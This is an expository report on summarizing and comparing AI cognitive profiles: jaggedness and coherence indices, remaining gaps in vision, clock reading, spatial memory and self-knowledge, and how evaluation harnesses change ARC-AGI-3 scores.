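Morris and colleagues summarize a profile with a jaggedness index, which is the standard deviation of the model's own z-scores:

J = √( Σ(z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ÷ N )

N is the number of tasks and z̄′ is the model's average z-score. A model with the same z-score on every task has an index of zero, however far above or below people it scores. With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two z-scores. That is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (half of 3.01) and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro (half of 1.81), so the newer model's profile is more even on these two tests.

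Morris and colleagues offer the example to illustrate the method, and its numbers should be treated only as an illustration. The mathematics baseline consists of students who did well enough in earlier contests to qualify for the AIME, while the puzzle baseline consists of online workers. A z-score of 2 is therefore much more impressive in mathematics than on the puzzles.

To see how much the baseline matters, we can keep the mathematics scores and change the human result for the puzzles. LeGris and colleagues also reported averages for one and two attempts, and we can use the leaderboard's 98% as a stand-in for an expert baseline if we keep the original standard deviation.

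| Human result for the puzzles | Mean | Index, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Index, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.8% | 1.14 | 0.56 |
| Two attempts | 60.2% | 1.41 | 0.83 |
| Three attempts (original) | 64.2% | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| One very good solver | 98% | 2.24 | 1.65 |

The official rules give AI systems two attempts, so the second row is a closer match than the one Morris and colleagues used. A model's index can double or triple from one row to another, but the drop from one model to the next is always close to 0.6. So the trend measured against a fixed baseline is more trustworthy here than the level of the index.

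A separate problem is that the standard deviation for the puzzles, 22.8 points, measures how much the puzzles differ in difficulty, whereas the formula needs a measure of how much people differ in skill. LeGris and colleagues report that 34% of participants solved every puzzle they tried and 17% solved none. This implies a standard deviation of at least 33 points among people, which would lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's index to about 1.35. That standard deviation still isn't quite right for a full-length test, because each person got only five puzzles and luck accounts for part of the spread.

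Clipping at 3 has no effect in this example. A limit of 2 would lower Gemini 3 Pro's index from 0.91 to 0.76, and a limit of 1 would lower it to 0.26. The limit would matter far more if the mathematics baseline came from ordinary adults. Suppose they averaged one correct answer out of 15, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Both models would then score more than eight standard deviations above the mean, and their mathematics z-scores would equal whatever limit the researchers picked. Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would be 2.0 with a limit of 3 and 3.0 with a limit of 5.

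Morris and colleagues mention median absolute deviation, a measure of spread built from medians, as an alternative to clipping. It is much less sensitive to extreme values, which is not always an advantage, because an extreme peak in one ability may be what a reader of the profile needs to know about.

The tests' maximum scores also affect the profile. A perfect AIME score is only 2.50 standard deviations above the human mean, and a perfect puzzle score is 1.57 above. A model that made no mistakes on either test would therefore have an index of 0.47 and look slightly jagged, only because the scales end at different points. Gemini 2.5 Pro could improve by fewer than two questions in mathematics but by 59 percentage points on the puzzles, so part of the later smoothing may be a ceiling effect.

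Newer models make this problem worse. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra has saturated both FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3. A profile built on those two tests would look almost flat and hide the model's trouble with everyday scenes.

Finally, two tasks are very few, so adding or repeating one can change the index noticeably. If we added a third task on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored exactly at its own average, its index would fall from 1.50 to 1.23. If we instead counted the mathematics result three times, which is roughly what including three similar mathematics tests would do, the index would be 1.30. Indexes can be compared between systems only if the tasks, the people and the limit are the same.

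### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

The jaggedness index measures how uneven a system's abilities are, regardless of how capable it is overall. For overall ability, Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten domain scores, which gives GPT-5 57%. They weight the domains equally to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. If knowledge, language and mathematics counted double, for example, GPT-5 would score 66%.

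Any such average allows compensation, meaning that a high score in one domain can offset a low one in another. The geometric and harmonic means allow less of it. For ten scores, the geometric mean is the tenth root of their product, and the harmonic mean is ten divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Both equal the arithmetic mean when all the scores are the same and fall below it when the scores are uneven.

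GPT-5's domain scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30 percent. The zero is for long-term memory storage, and the table shows how the three means change when only that score changes.

| Treatment of memory storage | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out (nine domains) | 63% | 58% | 53% |
| Scored as 0 | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| Scored as 0.0001% | 57% | 15% | 0% |
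| Scored as 1% | 57% | 39% | 9% |
| Scored as 30% | 60% | 54% | 49% |

GPT-5's zero for memory storage makes the choice of mean important, because a product that includes a zero is zero however good the other nine scores are. Without memory storage, the three means are only ten points apart, even though the other scores are uneven.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. The three means belong to one family:

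Mₚ = ( (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n )^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how much compensation the mean allows. It is 1 for the arithmetic mean and −1 for the harmonic mean, and the formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest single score. Fourati calculates the mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results:

coherence score = ½ ∫₋₁¹ Mₚ dp

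GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. Fourati used an earlier version of the domain scores, in which GPT-5's total was 58%. Using the later version changes the result by only about a point.

Fourati replaces every zero with a constant, one millionth of a full score, to keep the formula from breaking down. Without this constant, the geometric mean of 16% that Fourati reports for GPT-5 would be zero. As the table shows, a constant of 1% would have produced 39% on the later scores. The coherence score is the better choice because it is much less sensitive to the constant and would drop by only a point or two if the zero stayed a zero.

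The case for letting the weakest ability dominate the score is that abilities work together. A system that reasons well but forgets everything overnight cannot run a month-long project, and better reasoning will not help. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point when they compare a mind to an engine limited by its worst part, though this comparison is hard to reconcile with a score that adds the parts up. A coherence score also draws attention to the weakest ability. Raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0 to 30% would add three points to its average but more than double its coherence score, to roughly 55%.

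Fourati's other arguments are weaker. One is that very uneven abilities are associated with impairment in people, but this may not hold for AI systems. Another is that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, 10% and 18% in two configurations, are closer to its coherence score than to its average. But a percentage on a puzzle test depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles, so a close match between that percentage and the coherence score is not evidence that either measures general ability.

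Averaging has the advantage that every improvement counts and no single score can cancel out the others. Coherence scores can produce strange rankings. A system with 25% in every domain would have a coherence score of 25% and rank above GPT-5, although GPT-5 scores higher in nine of the ten domains. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would have a coherence score of about 38%.

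Rules that penalize the weakest score also depend heavily on how finely researchers divide the abilities, because with enough subdivisions almost any system or person will have a zero somewhere. When Fourati applied the geometric mean within domains, GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70% to 19%, and its speed score fell from 30% to about 0.01%, even though it reads and writes much faster than people.

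Floor effects cause a similar problem. Fourati also applied the method to 17 ordinary AI benchmarks, including MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems. GPT-5.1 scored 1% on it but 94% on the AIME. Removing MathArena Apex raises GPT-5.1's harmonic mean from 11% to 28%, but its arithmetic mean only from 58% to 62%. A low score on a test that nearly everyone would fail therefore lowers the harmonic mean as if it were a severe weakness, although the model is good at mathematics.

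The right kind of mean depends on how the tasks use the abilities. If a system will do many separate jobs that each need one ability, its average score is a fair guide to how many it can do. When one job needs several abilities at once, a failure in any of them can ruin the result, so a measure closer to a product makes more sense. No ordinary job needs all ten domains, though. Transcribing a meeting, for example, does not require mental rotation. A summary is therefore most useful when it covers only the abilities a particular job needs.

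## Which basic abilities do AI systems still lack?

Several of the low scores described so far come from 2024 and 2025 models, so each suspected gap needs checking against the newest results. A gap is closed here if the best systems now match people on tests that earlier systems failed, narrowing if scores have risen substantially but remain below the human level, and persistent if recent systems still fall far short or the cause of the gap has not changed.

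### Seeing what is in a picture

Psychologists divide vision into stages. Low-level vision compares simple features, such as the length or slant of two lines. Mid-level vision groups fragments into shapes, including shapes partly hidden behind others. High-level vision recognizes objects. Clinicians test these stages separately because brain damage can impair one stage but not another.

*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports how GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro performed on 51 tests between August and November 2024. Of these tests, 29 came from established test batteries and 22 from experimental psychology. The researchers generated most of the images with code or digitized them from clinical kits that are not online, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

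Clinicians treat a result as a deficit when it is more than two standard deviations below the mean of healthy adults. By this rule, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had deficits on 18 of 50 tests and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 16, whereas a healthy adult would have about one. The models were slightly better than people at recognizing objects, even from outlines or silhouettes, but did badly at comparing line lengths or circle sizes and at making out overlapping figures. The rule can exaggerate deficits on very easy tests, where people make so few mistakes that a handful of errors puts a model two standard deviations below them. But this cannot explain why all three models scored below chance on two tests of matching hidden or partly covered shapes.

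Newer models had similar trouble in January 2026. *BabyVision* has 388 questions about telling shapes apart, following lines, judging three-dimensional structure and continuing patterns. Adults scored 94.1%, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, about 15 points ahead of the next model. In a pilot study, Gemini was also about 20% behind six-year-olds. On questions that require connecting lines, adults scored 89.5%, compared with 31.6% for GPT-5.2 and 13.2% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

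People often solve such puzzles by drawing on the picture, so the designers also let image-generating models mark their answers directly on it. This helped the models follow lines and spot small differences, but the results were still unreliable. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from having to put a visual answer into words.

### Reading a clock

Most people learn in childhood to read an analogue clock, which requires telling two hands apart and judging their angles. In September 2025 Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a test with 180 clock faces. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) traces ClockBench results over the following year. The April figure below comes from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as reported in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026).

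| Date | Best model | Model's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Best of 11 models | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 High | 50.6% | 90.1% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 66.7% | 90.7% |

The models' difficulty with clocks was in seeing the hands. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, models that read a clock correctly almost always got the follow-up calculations right, such as converting to another time zone. Extra reasoning did not seem to help. On an earlier leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8% and GPT-5 High scored 11.1%. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 235B scored 39.4% in its ordinary version and 14.4% in its "thinking" version.

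A 24-point gap in clock reading remains, so Illingworth's claim that it "shut" once somebody made it a benchmark is premature, but the reasoning behind the claim is plausible. Anyone can produce unlimited labelled pictures of clocks, and a company that trains on them will get a better clock reader without necessarily improving the model's vision in general. Scores on tidy test images may also overstate how well a model reads a clock on a station wall. In March 2026, Choi, Lee and colleagues found in *It's Time to Get It Right* that models still had trouble with clocks in real-world scenes.

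### Seeing what a picture implies

In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored about 40 points below people on questions about everyday scenes. These questions test a different skill from *BabyVision*. Guo and colleagues point out that *BabyVision* tests what is explicitly present in an image, while their own questions require inferring what follows from it.

Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples that GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all got wrong. Shown a long shelf of law journals with gaps between them, each model answered that two more books would not fit. Each also described the taut chains of a horse-drawn plough as hanging slack. All three models gave the same wrong answers on all three attempts, so the errors were not random.

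Elorian helped build the test and chose examples of failures, so the examples don't indicate how often models fail. Some are also less convincing than others. In one, the models said that a traveller had entered a painted landscape from the lower-left side, but the accepted answer was the bottom edge.

### Knowledge of objects and space

Infants soon learn that a hidden object still exists (object permanence), and young children learn that someone across the table sees a different side of it. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested 12 such abilities in 230 models, the newest from early 2025. They used 1,503 questions about pictures and videos. In one test of object permanence, a video shows a ball disappearing under one of several cups, someone shuffles the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. The table gives the percentage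 of correct answers for some of the abilities.

| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist | 88 | 53 | 57 |
| Seeing what others see | 92 | 43 | 55 |
| Intuitive physics | 92 | 59 | 75 |
| Where one object ends and another begins | 86 | 87 | 79 |
| Understanding what others want | 82 | 85 | 88 |
| Using tools | 92 | 97 | 98 |

The models that Li and colleagues tested lacked some abilities that develop early in people and had others. Their scores show large gaps on hidden objects and other people's viewpoints, but GPT-4o matched people on object boundaries, which belongs to the earliest stage of development. Li and colleagues conclude that models are worse at early abilities than at late ones, but this ordering is doubtful. The researchers follow the stages of the psychologist Jean Piaget and put understanding what others want in the last one, whereas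 Spelke and Kinzler's core-knowledge theory counts a grasp of other agents' goals among the abilities of infants.

The published scores for two abilities appear to be swapped for some models. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 29% on seeing what others see and 80% on understanding what they want, while QVQ-72B, a reasoning model from the same company, scored 83% and 31%. Several other models show the same reversal. A swap is a more likely explanation than a real difference between such similar models, and it would make the scores for those two abilities unreliable for part of the list. The problem does not affect the object permanence scores.

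Accuracy increased less with model size on seven of nine early abilities than on the late ones, and larger models were worse at seeing what others see. Adding a definition of the concept to the prompt raised accuracy by more than six points, so models sometimes had relevant knowledge that they did not use. But some correct answers probably came from shortcuts. When the researchers altered 45 items so that the question stayed the same but the right answer flipped, many models that had done well on the originals did worse than chance on the altered ones.

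No tests comparable to those of hidden objects and viewpoints cover the models of late 2026. The closest recent evidence is Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, in which a model studies about 20 photographs of an apartment and draws its floor plan. On a scale where random plans score 0 and perfect plans score 1, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as the human score. This is a large advance in spatial reasoning, but people also find the task hard, so a model could match them on it and still fail to track a ball hidden under a cup.

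### Keeping track of places and rules

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh adapted three clinical tests into a benchmark named NeuroCognition and ran it on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They published the results in March 2026 in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*.

The first test is Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the pattern in a three-by-three grid and supplies the missing cell. The image version uses figures, while the text version uses strings of characters that follow a rule, such as a rising number of vowels.

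The second measures spatial working memory, the ability to keep track of places while acting on them. The program hides a token in one of several boxes, and the test-taker opens boxes one at a time until they find it. The program then hides another token in a box that has not yet held one, and repeats this until every box has held a token. The easy version has eight boxes, and the hard version has 12 boxes and two kinds of token, both hidden at once. Avoidable errors include reopening a box known to be empty and choosing a place where there is no box.

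score = (tokens found ÷ tokens required) × (1 − avoidable errors ÷ valid guesses)

The third is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a measure of cognitive flexibility. The test-taker matches a card to one of four others by colour, shape or number and learns only whether the match was correct. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without notice. The hard version adds background colour as a fourth possible rule. The score for each rule is five divided by the number of guesses it took. Even a perfect player scores below 1 on average, because finding a new rule takes extra guesses.

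Language models retain nothing between moves, so the researchers sent them the full game history every time. Eleven people played both with and without this history. The table uses their scores with the history, which is the fairer comparison.

| Test and version | People | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, text, hard | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boxes, image, easy | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
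| Boxes, image, hard | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Boxes, image and text, hard | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Cards, text, hard | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Cards, image, hard | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Both models were as good as people on text. Images caused them serious trouble only in the hard box game, and the trouble disappeared when the researchers added text. Weaker models did far worse with images. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.84 on the easy card test in text and 0.11 in images. Added complexity hurt some models even without images. GLM 4.6V, for example, fell from a perfect score on the text version of the easy box game to 0.57 on the text version of the hard one.

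On Raven's matrices, people correctly answered 43% of the multiple-choice text puzzles and 81% of the image puzzles. GPT-5 did better on text, scoring 54%, than on images, where it averaged 28% across seven kinds of puzzle. The best model on images, Qwen3-VL-235B, averaged 49%. The text and image puzzles are different, so these scores do not isolate the effect of pictures as well as the box and card games do, where the rules stay the same.

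Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people and models fail at different parts of the same task. People forget which boxes they have opened. Their average score on the box game rose from 0.90 to 0.98 when they could see the history, and all of them blamed their errors on memory. Models always have the history and still make mistakes, which the researchers interpret as difficulty using information they already have. That explanation fits some of the weaker models, which also made such mistakes in text. It cannot fully explain the errors of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which both played the hard text version perfectly. They could use the history when it was in words but not reliably when they had to extract it from pictures.

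The card results also conflict with an earlier finding by Hendrycks and colleagues, who gave GPT-5 no points for card sorting. Here it performed at the human level. The NeuroCognition prompt may have helped by listing the attributes that might matter and warning that the rule may change, though the human players got similar instructions. GPT-6 Astra later succeeded at finding unstated goals in ARC-AGI-3, so the best models probably no longer have a general problem with discovering rules.

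The evidence on the box game is more limited. Each model played each version three times, and Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0.79 had a standard deviation of 0.24. The human players were all aged 18 to 29.

### Remembering yesterday

GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for the kind of memory that lets someone learn an office's filing system on Monday and still know it on Tuesday. This is because of how developers build and run language models.

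A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer's software adjusts slightly after each batch of training examples to improve the model's predictions. After training, the developer fixes the weights, and the model computes every answer from them and its context, which is the text and images it receives in the current session. It therefore can't use anything from an earlier session unless software puts it back into the context.

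Developers could keep training a model while people use it, but new training tends to damage what the model learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Many users also share the same weights, so what a model learned from one user could reach all the others. A model that changes every day is also hard to test before release.

A fixed model cannot benefit from experience without notes, so the usual remedy is to have it write them, and evaluators now build this into their tests. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) describes a test in which models control a simulated robot on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then faces ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Andon Labs gives models a notepad that they keep through all 50 apartments in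 its test. The final scores in both tests also depend on vision and, in the first, on controlling a robot, so they do not measure memory separately.

Whether or not notes count as memory, they can hold only what the model can put into words or code, and the model has to interpret them correctly later. In one box game, Haznitrama and colleagues supplied automatic notes that included the line "Opened boxes: 12". The model first took this to mean that it had opened 12 boxes, and only then considered that it might mean box number 12. On average, such notes did not significantly improve scores on the game.

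Some researchers are trying to remove the cause instead. Titans, a design that Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed in 2024, has a memory component whose weights keep changing while the model is in use. In the two evaluations above, by contrast, a model carries information forward only in its notes or code.

### Knowing one's own limits

A person who is unsure of an answer can say so, look it up or ask someone. To do this, they need some sense of which of their answers are likely to be wrong. On a test that asks for a confidence level with every answer, someone who reports 90% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 67 right is overconfident by 23 percentage points.

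The best evidence of a gap is still *AwarenessBench*, in which the median 2025 model monitored its own thinking less well than high-school students did. The vision tests add little evidence because many don't let models express uncertainty. In the neuropsychological study, for example, the researchers told the models to give one definite answer even if they were uncertain, as clinicians often tell patients.

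Repeating a question is another way to find doubtful answers, since a model that is guessing will often give different answers. This would have worked for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the easy image version of the box game, where its score averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.38 over three runs. It would have failed on Elorian's examples from October 2026, where the models made the same mistake every time. Asking a different company's model would not have helped either, because all three gave the same answer.

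### Closed, narrowing and persistent gaps

| Ability | State in late 2026 | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and switching rules | Closed for the best models | Fairly firm, from two very different tests |
| Spatial working memory, text | Closed for the best models | Moderate, with few people and few runs |
| Spatial working memory, images | Probably narrowing | Weak, with no models newer than Gemini 3 Pro |
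| Reading clocks | Narrowing | Firm on test images, weaker for real scenes |
| Comparing shapes and following lines | Probably narrowing | Firm for January 2026, uncertain since |
| Inferring what a scene implies | Persistent | Fairly firm, with current models |
| Tracking hidden objects, seeing others' viewpoints | Unknown, large in early 2025 | Weak, because the models are old |
| Lasting memory in fixed weights | Persistent | Very firm, because it follows from the design |
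| Lasting memory with notes | Narrowing | Weak, because no test isolates it |
| Knowing one's own limits | Probably persistent | Moderate for 2025, weak since |

Models from different companies tend to share these gaps. In the neuropsychological study, the scores of any two models across the 51 tests correlated at about 0.8 or more. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, profiled six systems and found larger differences between abilities than between model families. Someone who finds a gap in one company's model should therefore test a competitor's model for the same gap before assuming it does better.

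## Does a low score mean that the ability is missing?

Every gap listed so far was inferred from a low score, but a test-taker can score low for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Linguists and psychologists therefore distinguish competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it on a particular occasion).

### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the grammar of their language, from performance, which is what they do with that knowledge under ordinary limits of memory and attention. For example, English grammar permits the sentence "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", but most people who hear it lose track of who bit whom. With a pencil and some time, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died. They already knew the grammar when they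 heard the sentence, but couldn't keep track of all its parts in memory.

Developmental psychologists also had to distinguish failing a test from lacking the ability, because babies can do so little to show what they know. Jean Piaget observed that babies younger than about eight months do not reach for a toy once a cloth covers it, and concluded that they do not know the toy still exists. But reaching also requires planning and controlling an arm. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested five-month-olds without requiring them to reach. The babies watched a screen tilt backwards towards a box hidden behind it, and they looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the space where the box stood. Piaget's task had probably underestimated what babies know. But an easier test can also be easier to pass without the ability it is meant to measure, which is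 why researchers still argue about looking times.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to AI in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). Firestone asks for "species-fair" comparisons and suggests three ways to get them: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Many of the paper's examples concern image classifiers, programs that assign one of a fixed set of labels to a picture. Some confidently label a patch of coloured static as an animal. A classifier has to choose a label, so it cannot report that an image is static with a slight resemblance to an armadillo. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which label a machine had chosen for such images, the people did better than chance. So some of the apparent difference between human and machine vision was a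 difference in the answers each could give.

### What can hold a score down

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf extended the argument to language models in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024). One form of the bias they describe is treating a model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability, while overlooking obstacles that the test created.

The input format is one such obstacle, as GPT-5's trouble with the image version of the hard box game showed. Unclear instructions are another. In one comparison, language models did worse than people on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had been trained on the task. Andrew Lampinen found that a large model given a short prompt with examples did better than the people had.

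Limits on answer length can also cause failures. In 2025, Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models failed completely on long versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The models had to write out every move, and the shortest solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 discs. Alex Lawsen replied that answers this long would not fit within the models' output limits, and that models did well when he asked for a program that generates the moves. Output limits do not explain every failure, because accuracy was already falling on versions with solutions short enough to fit.

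Too little reasoning time has a similar effect. A model can do only a fixed amount of computation for each word or word fragment it produces, so it may fail a problem with many steps if it has to answer at once but solve it if it can write out its working. Finally, the model may lack notes or tools that people in the comparison had, even if they had them only in memory.

These obstacles are real, but if they could excuse every failure, no result would ever count against a model. Anyone who claims that an ability is present but blocked needs to show that removing the obstacle, without supplying the answer, raises the score.

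### A test without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the best case for studying this question, because several groups have run the same models on it with different software. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), describes 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so players can rely only on basic notions such as objects, symmetry, gravity and agents with goals. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes do not help. In each game, an easy first level introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier.

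The score depends on how many actions a player takes. Thinking does not count as an action, and neither does using a tool. For each completed level,

level score = min(1.15, human reference ÷ player's actions)²

where the human reference is the number of actions that a median player needed. A system that takes twice as many actions as this gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third. The score for a game also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the system completed, so very efficient play on early levels cannot make up for failing the later ones.

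In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. These scores are low partly because the efficiency is squared, but also because the models completed very little. ARC Prize stopped a run after five times the human number of actions, so every completed level earned at least about 4% of its full value. A model that scored 0.5% therefore completed levels worth at most about an eighth of the total weight.

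At the time, ARC Prize gave each model a short prompt and no tools, and carried the model's replies, but not its private reasoning, over to the next turn. The organization compared this to a person walking into a testing centre with no preparation. Low scores under these conditions may not have meant that the models were unable to explore an unfamiliar situation or work out a goal for themselves.

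### The same model in different harnesses

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. This puzzled OpenAI, because the model had already finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to two features of the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

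OpenAI reran the model with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, compaction, replaced a long history with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens (words or word fragments). OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

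Zeng, Wang and colleagues went much further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness, Schema, has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this result, there are now three for one model on the same games.

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | What the model receives | Score on public games |
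|---|---|---|
| Official, July 2026 | Recent moves and its own brief notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's settings | Its earlier reasoning and summaries of it | 38.3% |
| Schema | A method for modelling and testing the rules | 95.4% |

The last figure is somewhat inflated, because the public games were open to anyone building a harness, and Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. But the weights were the same in all three rows, so the model could discover the rules of these games when it had a good procedure to follow. Its weakness was that it could not reliably come up with such a procedure and stick to it unaided, which is different from being unable to infer rules.

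None of these figures is comparable with the 7.8%, which comes from a separate set of 55 semi-private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts the 38.3% next to Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned that score on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's statements don't help convert scores between the two sets, because it describes the public games as easier in its technical report but harder in its testing policy.

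The cleanest comparison came in September, when ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported one model's results on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The provider adapter uses the model company's own features for long tasks. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that only the provider can read, and compacts long histories. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, at a cost of about $19,000.

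Astra's scores at different reasoning settings suggest why. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% over the same range, and was 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none" (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). Extra reasoning therefore helped a great deal with the standard harness, where the model kept losing its earlier thoughts, but hardly at all with the adapter, which let it keep them. Most likely, the model spent much of its effort in the standard harness reconstructing what it had already worked out.

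Constantin also warns against a comparison that spread widely at the time, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. The two scores come from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. The remaining 37 points came from changing the harness.

The later results follow the same pattern. ARC Prize's results table runs through late November 2026 and gives one score per model, without naming the harness. Most of the breakdown by harness comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

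| Model, 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% (presumably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points when the models work from their own notes, but trails it by two points in the adapter column. The two-point difference is too small to interpret, because ARC Prize runs each test only once and both scores are close to the maximum. A buyer who looked only at the adapter column would miss the substantial difference in the other.

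Many smaller models still do badly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% in October and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% in November. Some of these low scores may also depend on the harness more than they appear to. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model, compressed to run on a single graphics card. The agent tries short bursts of actions and records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. The comparison is loose, because the model and the games differ from those in ARC Prize's table and some of Frieder's submissions used additional training.

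The 37 points that GPT-6 Astra lost in the standard harness were not due to an inability to learn unfamiliar rules. The adapter is also the fairer way to compare models with people on this ability, because human players remembered their own reasoning from one move to the next. The standard harness measures whether a model can decide what to write down and then rely on only those notes, which is also worth knowing. ARC Prize now takes this view too, and its testing policy says the two harnesses are for "different evaluation questions". The low scores of the four models from March 2026 are harder to interpret, since nobody has published comparable adapter scores for them.

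### Do workarounds count?

The adapter's success leads to a broader dispute about what a profile should describe. Hendrycks and colleagues object to using long prompts in place of lasting memory, or internet searches in place of recalling facts. They think these "capability contortions" can make a system look more general than it is, so they prefer to test each narrow ability directly.

The best argument for this view is that a workaround covers a weakness only in the situations its designers foresaw. A search engine can find the capital of Mongolia but not what a colleague said in yesterday's meeting, unless someone wrote it down somewhere it can search. A system that passes a memory test by searching may therefore fail another task that needs memory, and its profile would not show this weakness.

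ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence of this. ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses using three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize also released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, so its scores are not evidence of a model's ability. The technical report concludes that engineered harnesses are not a useful way to measure progress towards general intelligence.

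Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including its built-in tools. People use products that include instructions, tools and sometimes other models, so a score for the bare model describes something that nobody uses. Companies often do not disclose how these parts work, and separating them may be impossible. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain also has specialized parts that work together; tests of a person's reasoning do not exclude memory.

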